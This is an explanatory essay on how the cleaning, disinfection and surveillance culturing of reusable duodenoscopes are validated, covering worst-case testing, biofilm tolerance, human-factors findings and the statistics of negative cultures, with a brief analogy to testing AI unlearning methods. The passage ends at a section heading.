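In 2016, Congress gave FDA the power to refuse clearance to a reusable device if its reprocessing data are inadequate, according to Shuren (2023) in *FDA Issues Two Warning Letters to Leading Manufacturer of Endoscopes*. Manufacturers must submit these data for certain devices, including reusable duodenoscopes.

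### Soiling the device

The engineer first lists the places hardest to clean. FDA's examples include fine channels, elevator channels, seals, shafts inside tubes, and surfaces that fit closely together. On a duodenoscope, the list would start with the crevices around the elevator. Older models also have a cap glued over the tip, which limits access to those crevices. FDA (2019) acknowledged this problem when it asked manufacturers to stop using the design.

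A process that works in the hardest place to clean will work everywhere else on the device, according to Ramanathan Dhakshinamoorthy, a quality engineer in the device industry interviewed in *Medical Device Cleaning Validation and IFUs Explained for Sterile Processing Teams* (Martonicz, 2026). This holds only if the engineer validating the process has found the hardest place. In Rotterdam the sludge was behind the glass of the light, where nobody expected fluid to go. FDA therefore wants manufacturers to show that fluid can't enter compartments meant to stay dry. If it can, they should show that cleaning works on every internal surface that might become contaminated during the device's life.

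Next the engineer chooses an artificial soil that resembles the material left on the device after use in a patient and is at least as hard to remove. FDA gives the example of a laryngoscope, an instrument for looking at the larynx, which picks up both blood and mucus. The mixture is harder to clean off than either substance alone, so testing them separately would miss the worst case. The soil should also contain at least two substances that a laboratory can measure, such as protein and organic carbon.

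FDA advises against judging cleaning by how many spores or other microbes it removes, so the test soil does not need to contain a tough bacterium. Spores might rinse away while the protein stays behind, and there is little evidence that removing one reliably indicates removing the other. Test organisms are for validating the disinfection or sterilisation step, which the manufacturer should do separately because a strong disinfectant could otherwise hide poor cleaning.

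The engineer applies test soil everywhere patient material could reach, then works the moving parts, because repeated movement can push soil deeper into a recess. If hospitals might not clean the device right after a procedure, the soil has to dry for the longest delay likely in practice.

A new device is also easier to clean than one that has been used repeatedly. Under ST98, semi-critical and critical devices go through full processing cycles, usually six, before the cleaning test, according to Nelson Labs' *How to perform cleaning validations of semi-critical and critical devices* (2023). Six cycles will reveal soil that builds up quickly but are less likely to reveal slow damage or residue that accumulates over months. A busy hospital will put a duodenoscope through six cycles within weeks. Heuvelmans and colleagues describe organic matter accumulating in the channels over repeated use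 until bacteria settle in it and form biofilm.

In 2019 the FDA proposed a much longer standard durability test, with 250 cycles of simulated use, cleaning, disinfection and sterilisation. Its outside advisers agreed that such testing should be standardised, partly because hospital staff often failed to recognise damage (Ferriter, 2019, *Reducing the Risk of Infection from Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*).

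The engineer then does the cleaning as weakly as the instructions permit. If the specified soak is 10 to 20 minutes, the test uses 10, and if the specified temperature is 45 ± 5 °C, the test uses 40 °C. The engineer flushes each channel with the smallest volume and the fewest repetitions allowed. Some judgement is still necessary, because enzymatic detergents work best within a certain temperature range, and the coldest water isn't necessarily the worst case.

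### Measuring what remains

To measure the remaining soil, the laboratory extracts it from the device, usually by flushing, brushing or shaking the device with a fluid, and then analyses the fluid. The engineer may have to take the device apart further than a hospital would. Too much fluid can dilute the soil until the instrument can't detect it.

Extraction never recovers everything, so the laboratory has to know what share it recovers. If an engineer puts 1,000 micrograms of protein on a duodenoscope and extracts 800 without cleaning it first, the extraction efficiency is 80%. If a cleaned duodenoscope later yields 40 micrograms, the estimated amount on it was 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50 micrograms. At an efficiency of 20%, the estimate would be 200 micrograms.

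The soiled, uncleaned duodenoscope in this example is a positive control. Without it, an extraction that recovered nothing would look the same as a perfect cleaning. FDA also recommends a negative control, an unsoiled device that goes through the same cleaning and extraction, to show how much of the signal comes from the device or the detergent. Two further controls use no device. One is plain extraction fluid. The other is extraction fluid with a small, known amount of soil added, which shows whether the fluid interferes with the measurement.

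Soil that survives cleaning is likely to be the soil that sticks hardest, so an extraction efficiency measured on a freshly soiled device may be too optimistic, and controls only partly fix this. FDA asks laboratories to include the components that are most difficult to remove when they measure efficiency. Another common approach is exhaustive extraction, in which the laboratory extracts the same device repeatedly until nothing more comes off and treats the total as the full amount, but that total leaves out any soil that never comes off.

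The engineer compares the corrected figure with a limit, which the manufacturer should have set before the test. Dhakshinamoorthy says that these limits come from a risk assessment, and that many manufacturers start from about 500 micrograms of organic carbon per device. That figure comes from a standard for orthopaedic implants, and manufacturers use it for other devices largely because many of those have no limit of their own. It may well be a sensible limit for a duodenoscope, but a duodenoscope, unlike an implant, is used in the gut of one patient after another.

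Testing too few devices can also miss an unreliable procedure. If a procedure leaves too much soil one time in ten, all three devices in a test will still pass 73% of the time. According to SAE International's *New Requirements for Medical Device Cleaning Validations* (2021), ST98 requires manufacturers to justify their sample size, and it covers this and several other points in more detail than the AAMI report it replaced.

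If a device fails, the manufacturer can redesign the part that trapped the soil, lengthen the cleaning, specify different tools or make the device single-use.

A procedure can also pass a test whose limit doesn't capture the danger. The manufacturer of AquaTYPHOON, an automated endoscope cleaner, had studies showing protein removal in line with ISO 15883-4 and 15883-5 and no more than six colonies left after reprocessing. *Novel water-based automated endoscope cleaning process vs conventional manual cleaning* (van der Ploeg, Severin and colleagues, 2025) objects that the studies didn't identify the organisms that grew, when even one colony of a gut bacterium would have been too many, and that it was unclear how many of the endoscopes were duodenoscopes. The paper then reports a trial of the machine on duodenoscopes in Rotterdam, where 16 of 100 cultures still grew organisms from the gut or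 mouth after full reprocessing. Manual cleaning had done no better (21.6%), so the trial doesn't count against the machine, but it does show that the earlier results revealed little about duodenoscopes.

### Counting what survives

Cleaning carries soil and microbes away, while disinfection and sterilisation kill the microbes that remain. Engineers express the killing as a log reduction:

log reduction = log₁₀ (count before ÷ count after)

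If a disinfectant reduces ten million bacteria to 100, the ratio is 100,000 and the log reduction is 5. Each additional unit is another factor of ten, so a 5-log reduction means that 99.999% of the bacteria were killed.

An endoscope's channels can hold ten billion microorganisms after a procedure, and a disinfectant that kills 99.999% of them (a 5-log reduction) would leave 100,000. This is one reason cleaning has to come first. If cleaning removes 99.99% (4 logs), a million reach the disinfectant and about ten survive it. This calculation assumes that the disinfectant works as well on the microbes left after cleaning as it did on the ones in its own test.

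A test can't demonstrate a larger reduction than its starting count allows. If a laboratory starts with a million spores and grows none after cleaning, it has shown a reduction of roughly six logs or more, but can't tell whether the true figure is seven or twenty.

### The half-cycle method

Direct testing is a problem for sterilisation, where the usual target is a one-in-a-million chance that a microbe survives (the sterility assurance level). To confirm that rate, a manufacturer would have to sterilise and culture several million duodenoscopes.

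Engineers can validate a sterilization cycle by testing half of it. They take a strip or vial carrying about a million spores of a species unusually resistant to the sterilant and put it in the part of the device that is hardest for the sterilant to reach. They then find the exposure time that reduces the million spores to about one, and set the full cycle at twice that time.

The calculation relies on the way microbes usually die. If D is the time needed to kill 90% of the spores, the number left after time t is

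N(t) = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

where N₀ is the starting number. Going from a million to one takes six reductions by a factor of ten, so the half cycle lasts 6D. The full cycle lasts 12D, and the expected number of survivors is 10⁶ × 10⁻¹², or 10⁻⁶. An average of a millionth of a spore per item means that about one item in a million carries a living spore.

If the half cycle leaves an average of one survivor per strip, about 37% of strips will have none by chance, so a single strip without growth is weak evidence that the average is lower. Ten strips without growth are much stronger evidence, because that result would occur only about once in 22,000 tries if the average were one.

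The method has a margin of safety because a properly cleaned device should carry far fewer than a million microbes, and most of them will be easier to kill than the test spores.

### When killing slows down

The half-cycle experiment covers only the first six logs of reduction. The other six are extrapolated on the assumption that killing stays log-linear, meaning that the same fraction of survivors dies each minute, down to the last organism. A graph of the logarithm of the count against time would then be a straight line.

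A small number of sheltered spores can invalidate the extrapolation from a half cycle to a full cycle without noticeably changing the experiment's result. Suppose that one of the million spores sits under a speck of dried protein, where the gas penetrates poorly and kills a tenth as fast. At the half cycle, an average of one exposed spore survives, and the sheltered spore has about a 25% chance of being alive. The expected total is 1.25 instead of 1, a difference too small for a laboratory to notice. At the full cycle, the chance that any exposed spore survives is one in a million, as intended, but the sheltered spore still has a 6% chance, which raises the overall risk to about one in 16.

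There is some evidence that duodenoscopes behave like this in practice. Heuvelmans and colleagues write that ethylene oxide penetrates organic residue and biofilm poorly. Most of the studies they review of hospitals that disinfected twice found no fall in the contamination rate. A second round should have killed nearly all the microbes that survived the first if they had been as exposed to the disinfectant as the rest. One study did find a fall, from 18% after one cycle of peracetic acid to below 1% after the third.

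The most likely explanation for the disappointing studies is that bacteria survived in places the disinfectant hardly reached. But bacteria that got onto the duodenoscope after disinfection, for example from rinse water, would produce the same pattern.

### A disinfectant tested on the wrong bacteria

A disinfectant's validation depends on which organism is tested and how that organism is living. Laboratories in Europe normally use a type strain, a reference strain that many laboratories keep so that their results are comparable. They test it as free-floating cells in liquid or as cells fixed to a surface, but not as a biofilm.

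*Tolerance of biofilm of a carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae* (Brunke, Konrat and colleagues, 2022) describes an outbreak in which the bacterium spread to 13 patients at a Berlin hospital between May and November 2014. This outbreak was separate from the one at the Charité two years earlier, though the bacteria were of a similar type. Investigators grew the strain from two duodenoscopes and a gastroscope. The hospital had strictly followed the manufacturer's instructions, and its disinfection machine had exposed each duodenoscope to 0.15% peracetic acid for ten minutes at 25 °C.

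The researchers tested whether the outbreak strain tolerated disinfectants unusually well by comparing it with a type strain of the same species. They counted a disinfectant as effective if it achieved at least a 5-log reduction. Hydrogen peroxide, glutaraldehyde and isopropanol worked equally well on both strains in liquid. The outbreak strain needed at least six times as much peracetic acid as the type strain, though even that was a tiny amount.

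They therefore tested peracetic acid in two harder settings, first on cells fixed to a surface and then on biofilm grown for 24 hours. The table gives the concentration needed for a 5-log reduction in ten minutes.

| How the bacteria were living | Type strain | Outbreak strain |
|---|---|---|
| Floating in liquid | 0.0005% or less | 0.003% |
| Fixed to a surface | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| In a 24-hour biofilm | 0.15% | 1% |

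The 0.15% dose used on the duodenoscopes was effective against the type strain in all three tests, but against the outbreak strain in only two. For the outbreak strain, the dose appeared to have a fifty-fold margin of safety in liquid but had no margin on a surface, and killing the strain in biofilm took nearly seven times as much.

The procedure failed only against the outbreak strain in a biofilm. A cautious engineer who tested the outbreak strain with the standard tests, or the type strain with the biofilm test, would have approved it. People often look for weaknesses by varying one condition at a time, which would have missed this problem.

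The hospital also could not simply have used stronger peracetic acid. Brunke and colleagues warn that it would damage the duodenoscope, and that the resulting cracks would give biofilm more places to form.

They conclude that their study directly links biofilm, tolerance to the disinfectant and the outbreak, which slightly overstates the evidence. They grew the biofilm in the laboratory from one patient's isolate, and they don't report finding biofilm inside the duodenoscopes. The experiment also left out manual cleaning, which ought to remove much of a young biofilm before disinfection. The outbreak ended after the manufacturer replaced parts of the duodenoscopes and the hospital switched to glutaraldehyde at 55 °C, and the researchers acknowledge they can't tell which change mattered more. They also tested only one outbreak strain, so other hospital strains may be easier to kill.

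Even the narrower finding is serious. The hospital's dose met the usual standard, yet a strain that was infecting its patients could survive that dose in biofilm.

### Instructions that staff could not follow

In the laboratory, a trained engineer carries out every step of the cleaning procedure. In 2015 the FDA ordered the three companies that sold duodenoscopes in the United States (Fujifilm, Olympus and Pentax) to study whether hospital staff could also carry out every step. Such studies, called human-factors studies, examine how people use a product and where they go wrong.

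The first results, in December 2018, were poor. According to an FDA statement reported by RAPS, staff found the manuals hard to understand and follow. MedTech Dive reported that some staff skipped cleaning steps without realising it. By August 2019, FDA had concluded that hospitals could not reliably follow many of the steps. The Fujifilm and Olympus studies suggested that users often failed to complete reprocessing successfully.

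Van der Ploeg and colleagues cite FDA's studies as showing that staff performed more than 60% of manual cleaning tasks improperly. This figure is only a rough indication of how often errors occur, because FDA's 2019 safety communication gives no percentage and "improperly" could cover anything from a slightly short flush to skipping the brushing.

Olympus' *Working Together to Learn More* lists four areas where the company's study showed that staff needed more training: brushing the duodenoscope's tip thoroughly, including the elevator; raising and lowering the elevator during certain steps; drying the outside and the ports; and setting the elevator to an intermediate position before machine disinfection. Three of the four involve the elevator, where the procedure had the least room for error.

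Engineers' worst-case tests use the weakest cleaning conditions that the instructions allow, but hospital staff often do less than that. The tests give some margin to a technician who soaks the device for 10 minutes when colleagues soak it for 20, but they do not protect against one who never raises the elevator.

Errors are more likely in long procedures. If a procedure has 100 steps and a technician gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, only 37% of cleanings will be free of error. Fatigue also contributes to errors. *EVOTECH® endoscope cleaner and reprocessor (ECR) simulated-use and clinical-use evaluation* cites work showing that flushing channels by hand can cause repetitive strain injuries and that pumps deliver the right volume more reliably. It also mentions staff who failed to clean a channel because they didn't know it was there.

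A laboratory test shows that a device will be clean enough if someone carries out every step of the procedure. A hospital can rely on that result only if its staff carry out those steps in routine use. If they can't, they are using a different procedure from the one the manufacturer validated. FDA's guidance likewise asks manufacturers to show both that the method works and that the instructions convey it clearly to the user. Under FDA's regulations, the labelling is part of the design that manufacturers must validate.

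For such a test, FDA recommends recruiting people like those who will do the job, dressing them in the gloves and face shields they would wear, and reproducing any feature of the workplace that might affect them. Observers record what the participants do and then ask them about each error and hesitation. If the manufacturer then makes significant changes to the instructions, it should check that they solved the problem. FDA also allows participants to describe what they would do as they read the instructions, instead of doing it. This seems a much weaker test, since a technician who can describe raising the elevator may still forget to do it on the fifth duodenoscope of the day.

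People disagree about how to respond to such findings. In November 2019, FDA's advisers recommended concentrating on training and oversight, and considered high-level disinfection adequate for a duodenoscope that staff had cleaned properly. *FDA Panel* (Firth, 2019) reports that some of them saw badly trained, low-paid and bullied workers as a key part of the problem. In August 2019, FDA had said that the best solution was a device that is easier to reprocess or needs no reprocessing.

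If people in a realistic test keep missing the same steps, changing the device or the instructions makes more sense than reminding each new technician. Better training and working conditions would surely help too.

### Asking the same of an unlearning method

Anyone who relies on a removal procedure can ask whether its developers tested it on the hardest form of the hazard, in the hardest place, and with the people who will use it. The same questions apply to AI models. A developer might show that an unlearning method removes facts that appeared only a few times in a model's training data. This is weak evidence that the method would remove a dangerous technique described in thousands of training documents. The developer might also test the model only with direct questions and miss knowledge that would come out in the middle of a long programming task. As with the Berlin strain, the most important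 test may be one that combines these difficulties.

A cleaning method's reliability also depends on who runs it. The researchers who invent a method usually adjust its settings by hand until it works on their own model. An engineer at another company may run it with the default settings on a model three times the size, and the company needs to know how reliable the method is when used that way.

The half-cycle method has no counterpart for unlearning, because it depends on spores dying at a known rate under the right conditions. Nobody has a comparable law for how quickly unlearning weakens a capability, so a developer who runs the process for twice as long has no basis for claiming that the remaining risk is a million times smaller.

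## Testing the cleaned device and reading a negative result

A hospital that wants evidence about its own duodenoscopes has to sample them after reprocessing and try to grow microbes from the samples. FDA's *Duodenoscope Surveillance Sampling and Culturing Protocols* (2018), written with CDC, the American Society for Microbiology, the manufacturers and outside experts, describes how to do this. The protocol is voluntary and replaced an interim CDC method from 2015 that had not been validated.

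### Taking the sample

Sampling takes two people, so that one of them can avoid touching anything unsterile. The sampler wears a sterile gown and gloves and does the brushing. The second person opens the packets and holds the rest of the duodenoscope. They start by inspecting the tip at tenfold magnification. If they see debris, they take the sample anyway, report a reprocessing failure and have the duodenoscope cleaned again.

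The sampler runs a moist swab along the seam where a fixed cap meets the tip, then samples the recess around the elevator. On Olympus and Fujifilm models, the sampler puts 1 mL of sterile water into the recess with the elevator lowered, draws it in and out of a pipette five times, and repeats this with the elevator raised. The sampler then brushes the recess while the other person moves the elevator up and down. After brushing, the sampler flushes the recess again with fresh water.

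Staff flush the instrument channel, through which the doctor passes tools, with 20 mL of sterile water, pass a long brush through it once, and flush it with another 20 mL. If the elevator wire has an open channel, they flush that with 3 mL. A sealed wire channel, like the one in the Rotterdam duodenoscope, has no opening to sample through. They collect all the water in one container and add the swab head and the brush heads, because bacteria may cling to the bristles.

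*Surveillance of Endoscopes* found that flushing a channel recovered an average of 17 colonies, while flushing it, pulling a tight-fitting brush through, and flushing again recovered 43. Ordinary bristle brushes are less thorough, and *Sterile Reverse Osmosis Water Combined with Friction Are Optimal* reports that they left tracks of residue where the bristles missed the channel wall.

The staff then add 45 mL of a neutralising broth, which stops leftover disinfectant from acting and helps damaged bacteria recover. Without it, bacteria that could still infect a patient might fail to grow on the plate. The staff keep the container cold so that a few harmless bacteria don't multiply on the way to the laboratory.

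The laboratory draws the whole sample, about 90 mL, through a filter with 0.45-micrometre pores, which trap the bacteria. A technician lays the filter on a blood agar plate, keeps it at 35 to 37 °C for 72 hours and checks for colonies each day. Because the whole sample goes through the filter, a single living bacterium can produce a visible colony.

Meanwhile, the staff disinfect the duodenoscope again, because sampling involves handling it and leaves it wet, and the hospital may quarantine it. The FDA lets hospitals release it after 48 hours if nothing has grown, but the plate stays in the incubator for a third day in case damaged bacteria are slow to grow. The FDA calls this a compromise. If a colony appears on the third day, a doctor may already have used the duodenoscope on a patient.

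### What counts as a failure

The protocol divides organisms by how often they cause disease. The high-concern group includes *E. coli*, *Klebsiella*, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, *Staphylococcus aureus*, enterococci and yeasts. The low- and moderate-concern group is mostly bacteria from skin, dust and the mouth.

| Colonies on the plate | High-concern organism | Low- or moderate-concern organism |
|---|---|---|
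| 0 | No action | No action |
| 1 to 10 | Action | No action |
| 11 to 100 | Action | Alert |
| More than 100 | Action | Action |

"Action" for a high-concern organism means the hospital takes the duodenoscope out of use, reviews how staff clean it, reprocesses it and cultures it again before the next patient. The hospital should also consider notifying earlier patients. An "alert" means the hospital reviews its cleaning and sampling methods but may keep the duodenoscope in use.

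The limits for low- and moderate-concern organisms are based on expert opinion. FDA says that the clinical relevance of these limits is unclear and that hospitals should adjust them once they know their own usual counts. Any growth of a high-concern organism exceeds the limit, so one stray cell on a glove can cause a clean duodenoscope to fail.

### What a culture can miss

The three manufacturers tested the protocol by putting small numbers of *S. aureus* and *E. coli* on duodenoscopes and sampling them, and recovered between 65% and 100% of the bacteria. If a duodenoscope carries five such bacteria and sampling has a 65% chance of recovering each one, the chance of recovering none is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. The method is therefore very good at finding loose bacteria in the places it samples.

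Bacteria that have survived brushing and disinfection are probably stuck to the surface. The validation has the same weakness as measuring extraction efficiency on fresh soil, since newly added cells haven't had time to form a biofilm. Some places also go unsampled. The protocol makes sampling the air and water channels optional, and *Comparative Study of Microbiological Monitoring Results from Three Types of Sampling Methods* found bacteria more often when staff sampled the entire channel than when they sampled only the usual part.

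Some bacteria, including *Haemophilus* and *Mycobacterium*, won't grow under these conditions, according to FDA. Others could grow unnoticed among harmless colonies, as may have happened in Paris. According to slides by Haugen, Alfa and colleagues (2018), in *Duodenoscope Surveillance Sampling and Culturing*, CDC's interim method also used a plate of MacConkey agar, which suppresses many skin bacteria and lets gut bacteria grow. The current protocol uses only blood agar.

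The interim method also required a positive control and two negative controls with each duodenoscope. The current method calls for only routine checks of the culture medium, which show that bacteria can grow on the plate but not that staff can recover them from a duodenoscope. FDA explains that hospitals can't deliberately contaminate an instrument they will use on patients. It suggests watching staff take samples and having laboratories send each other samples with a known number of bacteria. A hospital could also practise on a retired duodenoscope. Without checks like these, it has to assume that its staff recover bacteria as well as the manufacturers' staff did.

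### A faster test that measures something else

Some hospitals use a quicker test for ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a molecule that cells use to carry energy. Chemicals in the test make ATP glow, and staff measure the light with a handheld meter in the department. Human cells and secretions contain a lot of ATP, so a high reading after washing suggests that material from the patient is still there. A few hundred bacteria could remain despite a low reading, because bacteria contain very little ATP.

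ATP readings match culture results less closely after disinfection. *Optimization of colonoscope bedside precleaning protocol* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between ATP readings and bacterial counts while staff were cleaning colonoscopes, but only 0.24 after high-level disinfection. By then most of the living bacteria are gone, and the remaining ATP may come from dead cells or from bacteria that won't grow in culture.

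A duodenoscope can pass an ATP test and still be contaminated. In the Canadian trial reported in *Effect of Disposable Elevator Cap Duodenoscopes on Persistent Microbial Contamination*, Forbes, Elmunzer and colleagues (2023) disinfected every duodenoscope twice and cultured only those that had passed an ATP scan. Even so, 24 of 214 cultures from standard duodenoscopes (11.2%) failed, as did 8 of 208 (3.8%) from a design with a disposable cap. A culture from one duodenoscope grew 2,368 colonies of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Many of the other failures involved skin or environmental bacteria, because the trial counted ten colonies of any organism as a failure.

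*No relation between adenosine triphosphate after manual cleaning and presence of microorganisms* (2022) tested whether an ATP reading taken after manual cleaning could predict the culture result after disinfection. On detachable duodenoscope caps, the ATP test flagged 45.6% of those that later grew bacteria and correctly passed 54.7% of those that didn't. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the test flagged caps at random. The sums for the elevator and the channel were slightly lower. The readings may have measured dirt correctly, because disinfection can kill the bacteria on a badly washed instrument, but they were no use for deciding which duodenoscopes were safe.

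In 2018, FDA accepted ATP as a marker of cleaning, provided that hospitals didn't use it in place of a culture. But in August 2019, FDA warned hospitals not to use ATP test strips to assess duodenoscope cleaning, because it had not evaluated how well the strips work for this.

### The contamination rate FDA did not expect

In 2015, FDA ordered the three manufacturers to culture duodenoscopes in ordinary hospital use, in addition to the human-factors studies. The work went slowly, and in March 2018 FDA sent all three companies warning letters for failing to provide enough data.

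In the first results, which came that December, up to 3% of properly collected samples grew a high-concern organism, and up to another 3% grew more than 100 colonies of low-concern organisms (Shuren, *Statement from Jeff Shuren, M.D., J.D., Director of the Center for Devices*). By March 2019 the figures had risen to 5.4% and 3.6%. FDA (2019) disclosed that the studies were designed assuming that fewer than 0.4% of samples would be contaminated.

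The final results were no better. High-concern organisms grew in 6.0% (48 of 794) of samples from a Pentax model, and in 4.1% and 6.6% of samples from two types of Olympus duodenoscope. Fujifilm withdrew its older model before completing the study.

Okamoto and colleagues, most of whom work for Olympus, published the company's results in full. If the true rate had been 0.4%, about seven of their 1,709 samples would have contained high-concern organisms, but 91 did. Another 13 samples grew more than 100 colonies of other organisms, and only about a third of all samples grew nothing. Fifteen of the 16 sites had at least one high-concern result, so a few careless hospitals can't explain the rate.

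Of the 70 high-concern organisms grown from the older type of duodenoscope, 40 normally live in the gut, compared with 9 of the 38 from the newer type. The rest of those from the newer type came mostly from skin, water or the surroundings. A gut organism is stronger evidence that something survived from a previous patient, although it could also have reached the duodenoscope from a contaminated sink or bench.

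### How a weaker test produced the 0.4%

The assumed rate came from a five-year review of endoscope cultures that Gillespie and colleagues published in 2008. As Okamoto and colleagues explain, Gillespie's team flushed the channels with 10 mL of water, concentrated the bacteria into 1 mL and cultured only a tenth of that.

If the concentrated fluid held a single bacterium, it had a 10% chance of ending up on the plate. The chance that at least one reached the plate was 41% with five bacteria and 65% with ten. The method found heavy contamination but missed most light contamination. The laboratory would have recorded a duodenoscope as clean whenever the method missed its contamination, whether heavy or light.

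Okamoto's team estimated how much this mattered by counting only samples with at least ten high-concern colonies. That left 18 of their 1,709 samples, or 1.1%, so the less sensitive count lowered the measured contamination rate by about four-fifths. The remaining gap between 1.1% and 0.4% could come from the lack of brushing, or from real differences between the hospitals or their instruments.

### Bacteria that arrive after cleaning

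The bacteria in a positive culture may have survived reprocessing, or they may have landed on the duodenoscope afterwards, in the disinfecting machine, in the storage cabinet or from someone's hands. The instrument is equally dangerous to the next patient in both cases. The bacteria may also have come from the sampler's glove or brush, in which case the result is a false positive. FDA's *Duodenoscope Sampling and Culturing* (2018), a webinar on the protocol, warns that brushing the instrument channel is the step most likely to introduce outside bacteria.

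The Olympus study tried to measure this with duodenoscopes that had just been sterilised with ethylene oxide gas. At three sites, staff sampled the sterilised duodenoscopes directly, and 21 of 25 samples still grew microbes. Staff ran a second group through the hospital's disinfecting machine before sampling. Of those 59 samples, 47 grew microbes and one grew a high-concern organism, *Pseudomonas luteola*. Most growth of one to ten colonies on a hospital's plates is therefore probably background from handling, which supports the protocol's decision to ignore that much growth from low-concern organisms.

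It's harder to say how many of the 91 high-concern results were background. One positive in 59 is 1.7%, but with so few samples the true rate could be between almost zero and about 9%. At the top of that range, handling could account for every high-concern result in the study.

Counting only gut organisms gives a better estimate of contamination, between 32 and 49 samples. The published totals don't give an exact number because some samples grew more than one organism. This range is 1.9% to 2.9% of all samples, still roughly five to seven times the assumed rate. Handling seems to have inflated the 5.3% figure, but it doesn't seem to account for all of it.

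Staff wore the wrong protective equipment or broke sterile technique during sampling in 42 of the 101 cases reviewed after contaminated results. This is weak evidence that the mistakes caused the contamination, because the study gives no comparable figure for clean results. If staff made the same mistakes in 40% of the clean samplings, the mistakes would not explain the contaminated results. The same objection applies to the reprocessing lapses that reviewers found in 26 of 94 cases.

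Okamoto's team also swabbed floors, drains and machine lids at seven sites. They found eight kinds of high-concern organism, five of which had also turned up on duodenoscopes. The bacteria could have spread in either direction between the duodenoscopes and their surroundings. All three manufacturers named environmental contamination as a possible cause of their results, and FDA took this as a reason to handle and store clean duodenoscopes more carefully. Gloves, dry channels and a clean bench are inexpensive precautions, even if nobody knows how much contamination they would prevent.

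### Why published rates run from 0.4% to 30%

*Rate and impact of duodenoscope contamination* (2020) pooled 15 studies and estimated that 15.25% of patient-ready duodenoscopes were contaminated (95% confidence interval 11.7 to 18.8%). This often-quoted figure depends heavily on how the studies are combined. Across all the studies, 925 of 13,112 samples were contaminated, or 7.1%. The pooled estimate is about twice as high because the method assumes that the true rate varies between studies, and so gives small studies more weight than their share of the samples.

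The studies also defined "contaminated" differently. *No relation between adenosine triphosphate after manual cleaning and presence of microorganisms* notes that only 40% of them reported their colony threshold, and that these thresholds ranged from more than one colony to more than 100. A large Dutch study that found a 15% contamination rate counted mouth bacteria, which FDA's protocol mostly treats as a lesser concern. An average of such results has no clear meaning. The Olympus and Pentax figures are a better guide for American hospitals because they use one protocol and one definition.

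Oddly, the pooled rate was lower in studies that followed an outbreak (5.7%) than in the others (21.5%). Hospitals may clean more carefully after patients fall ill. But only four studies followed an outbreak, and the confidence interval for their pooled rate is 0 to 12.4%.

A programme at the University of Kentucky found rates between these extremes. *Implementation and assessment of a postreprocessing endoscope surveillance program* (Desmond, Fursman and colleagues, 2026) describes its cultures from 2019 to mid-2024. The hospital cultured duodenoscopes weekly, and any gastrointestinal endoscope after use on a patient known to carry carbapenem-resistant bacteria.

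Nine of 94 weekly duodenoscope cultures were positive (9.6%), as were 6 of the 69 taken after a scope was used on a known carrier (8.7%). Gastroscopes, which have no elevator, tested positive much more often, in 49 of 189 cultures (25.9%). Desmond's team suggests that staff may have taken more care with duodenoscopes because of their reputation. These rates may include organisms of low concern, so they aren't directly comparable with Olympus's 5.3%.

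### How many clean samples show a low rate

If a hospital cultures its duodenoscopes 100 times and every plate is clean, the true contamination rate could still be above zero. A hospital with a 1% contamination rate would get 100 clean plates about 37% of the time.

If each sample has a probability p of being positive, the chance that n independent samples are all negative is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

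(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hospital with 100 clean samples can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.4%, it would need about 750 clean samples. If it owns ten duodenoscopes and cultures each one monthly, collecting that many would take more than six years. A single positive would raise the requirement to nearly 1,200 samples.

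Even this is optimistic, because the formula gives an upper limit on the rate of positive tests, and a test can miss contamination. If the test detects only half of the contaminated duodenoscopes, the upper limit on the contamination rate doubles to 6/n, and the hospital needs 1,500 negative samples.

The samples also have to be independent, and samples from the same duodenoscope often aren't. In the trial by Forbes and colleagues, two of the nine standard duodenoscopes produced 13 of the 24 failures. One of those two failed 8 of its 24 cultures, while several others failed only once. A hospital that collected 750 clean samples from three good duodenoscopes would still know little about a fourth.

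### One negative culture, then another

The formula for groups of samples doesn't say whether a particular duodenoscope is safe. For that, the hospital needs to know how common contamination was before the test and what share of contaminated instruments the test detects. If p is the first of these figures and s the second, and the test never flags a clean instrument, the chance that a duodenoscope is contaminated despite a negative culture is

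p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If 5% of duodenoscopes are contaminated and a culture detects half of those, then among 1,000 duodenoscopes the first culture detects 25 of the 50 contaminated ones and misses 25. The risk of contamination after one negative culture is therefore 25 in 975, the 2.6% worked out earlier. If a second culture has an independent 50% chance of detecting each of the remaining 25, it misses 12 or 13, and the risk after two negatives falls to 1.3%. Under the same assumption, a third negative halves the risk again.

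That calculation assumes that the test misses contamination by chance, for example because a brush passed to one side of a colony. But if the bacteria sit behind a seal or in a channel that nobody samples, the second culture will miss them for the same reason as the first.

Suppose that in 25 of the 50 contaminated duodenoscopes the bacteria are where no sample reaches, and that the test always finds them in the other 25. The test still detects half of the contaminated instruments, so one negative result leaves a 2.6% risk of contamination. Repeating the test doesn't lower that risk, because it misses the same 25 instruments every time.

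The truth is probably somewhere in between. The last row of the table assumes that no culture can detect 20 of the 50, and that each culture detects five-sixths of the other 30.

| Why the test misses half | After one negative | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Bacteria where no sample reaches | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Mostly out of reach, partly chance | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

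A hospital can't tell from one round of cultures which row it is in. Repeated negatives can all be wrong, as they were in Rotterdam, where surveillance missed the same contaminated duodenoscope at least five times. To learn more from another test, the hospital has to change the method by sampling other channels, using a different brush, looking for bacterial DNA or taking the tip apart.

A negative result is less reassuring when the device was more likely to be contaminated before the test. FDA allows a duodenoscope that has failed its culture to return to use after another round of reprocessing, if the next culture is acceptable and the review found no breach in the cleaning. The 5% figure no longer applies to that duodenoscope. If there is an even chance that the extra cleaning worked, and the test detects contamination half the time, a duodenoscope that tests negative still has a one-in-three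 chance of being contaminated.

Handling can cause false positives. If it puts a high-concern organism on 2% of clean duodenoscopes, the 1,000 in the example would produce 25 true positives and 19 false ones. The hospital can't tell them apart from the plates, so it has to treat them all as real. A false positive leads to another cleaning and a few days without the instrument, which is usually much less harmful than using a contaminated one.

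### Whether hospitals should culture routinely

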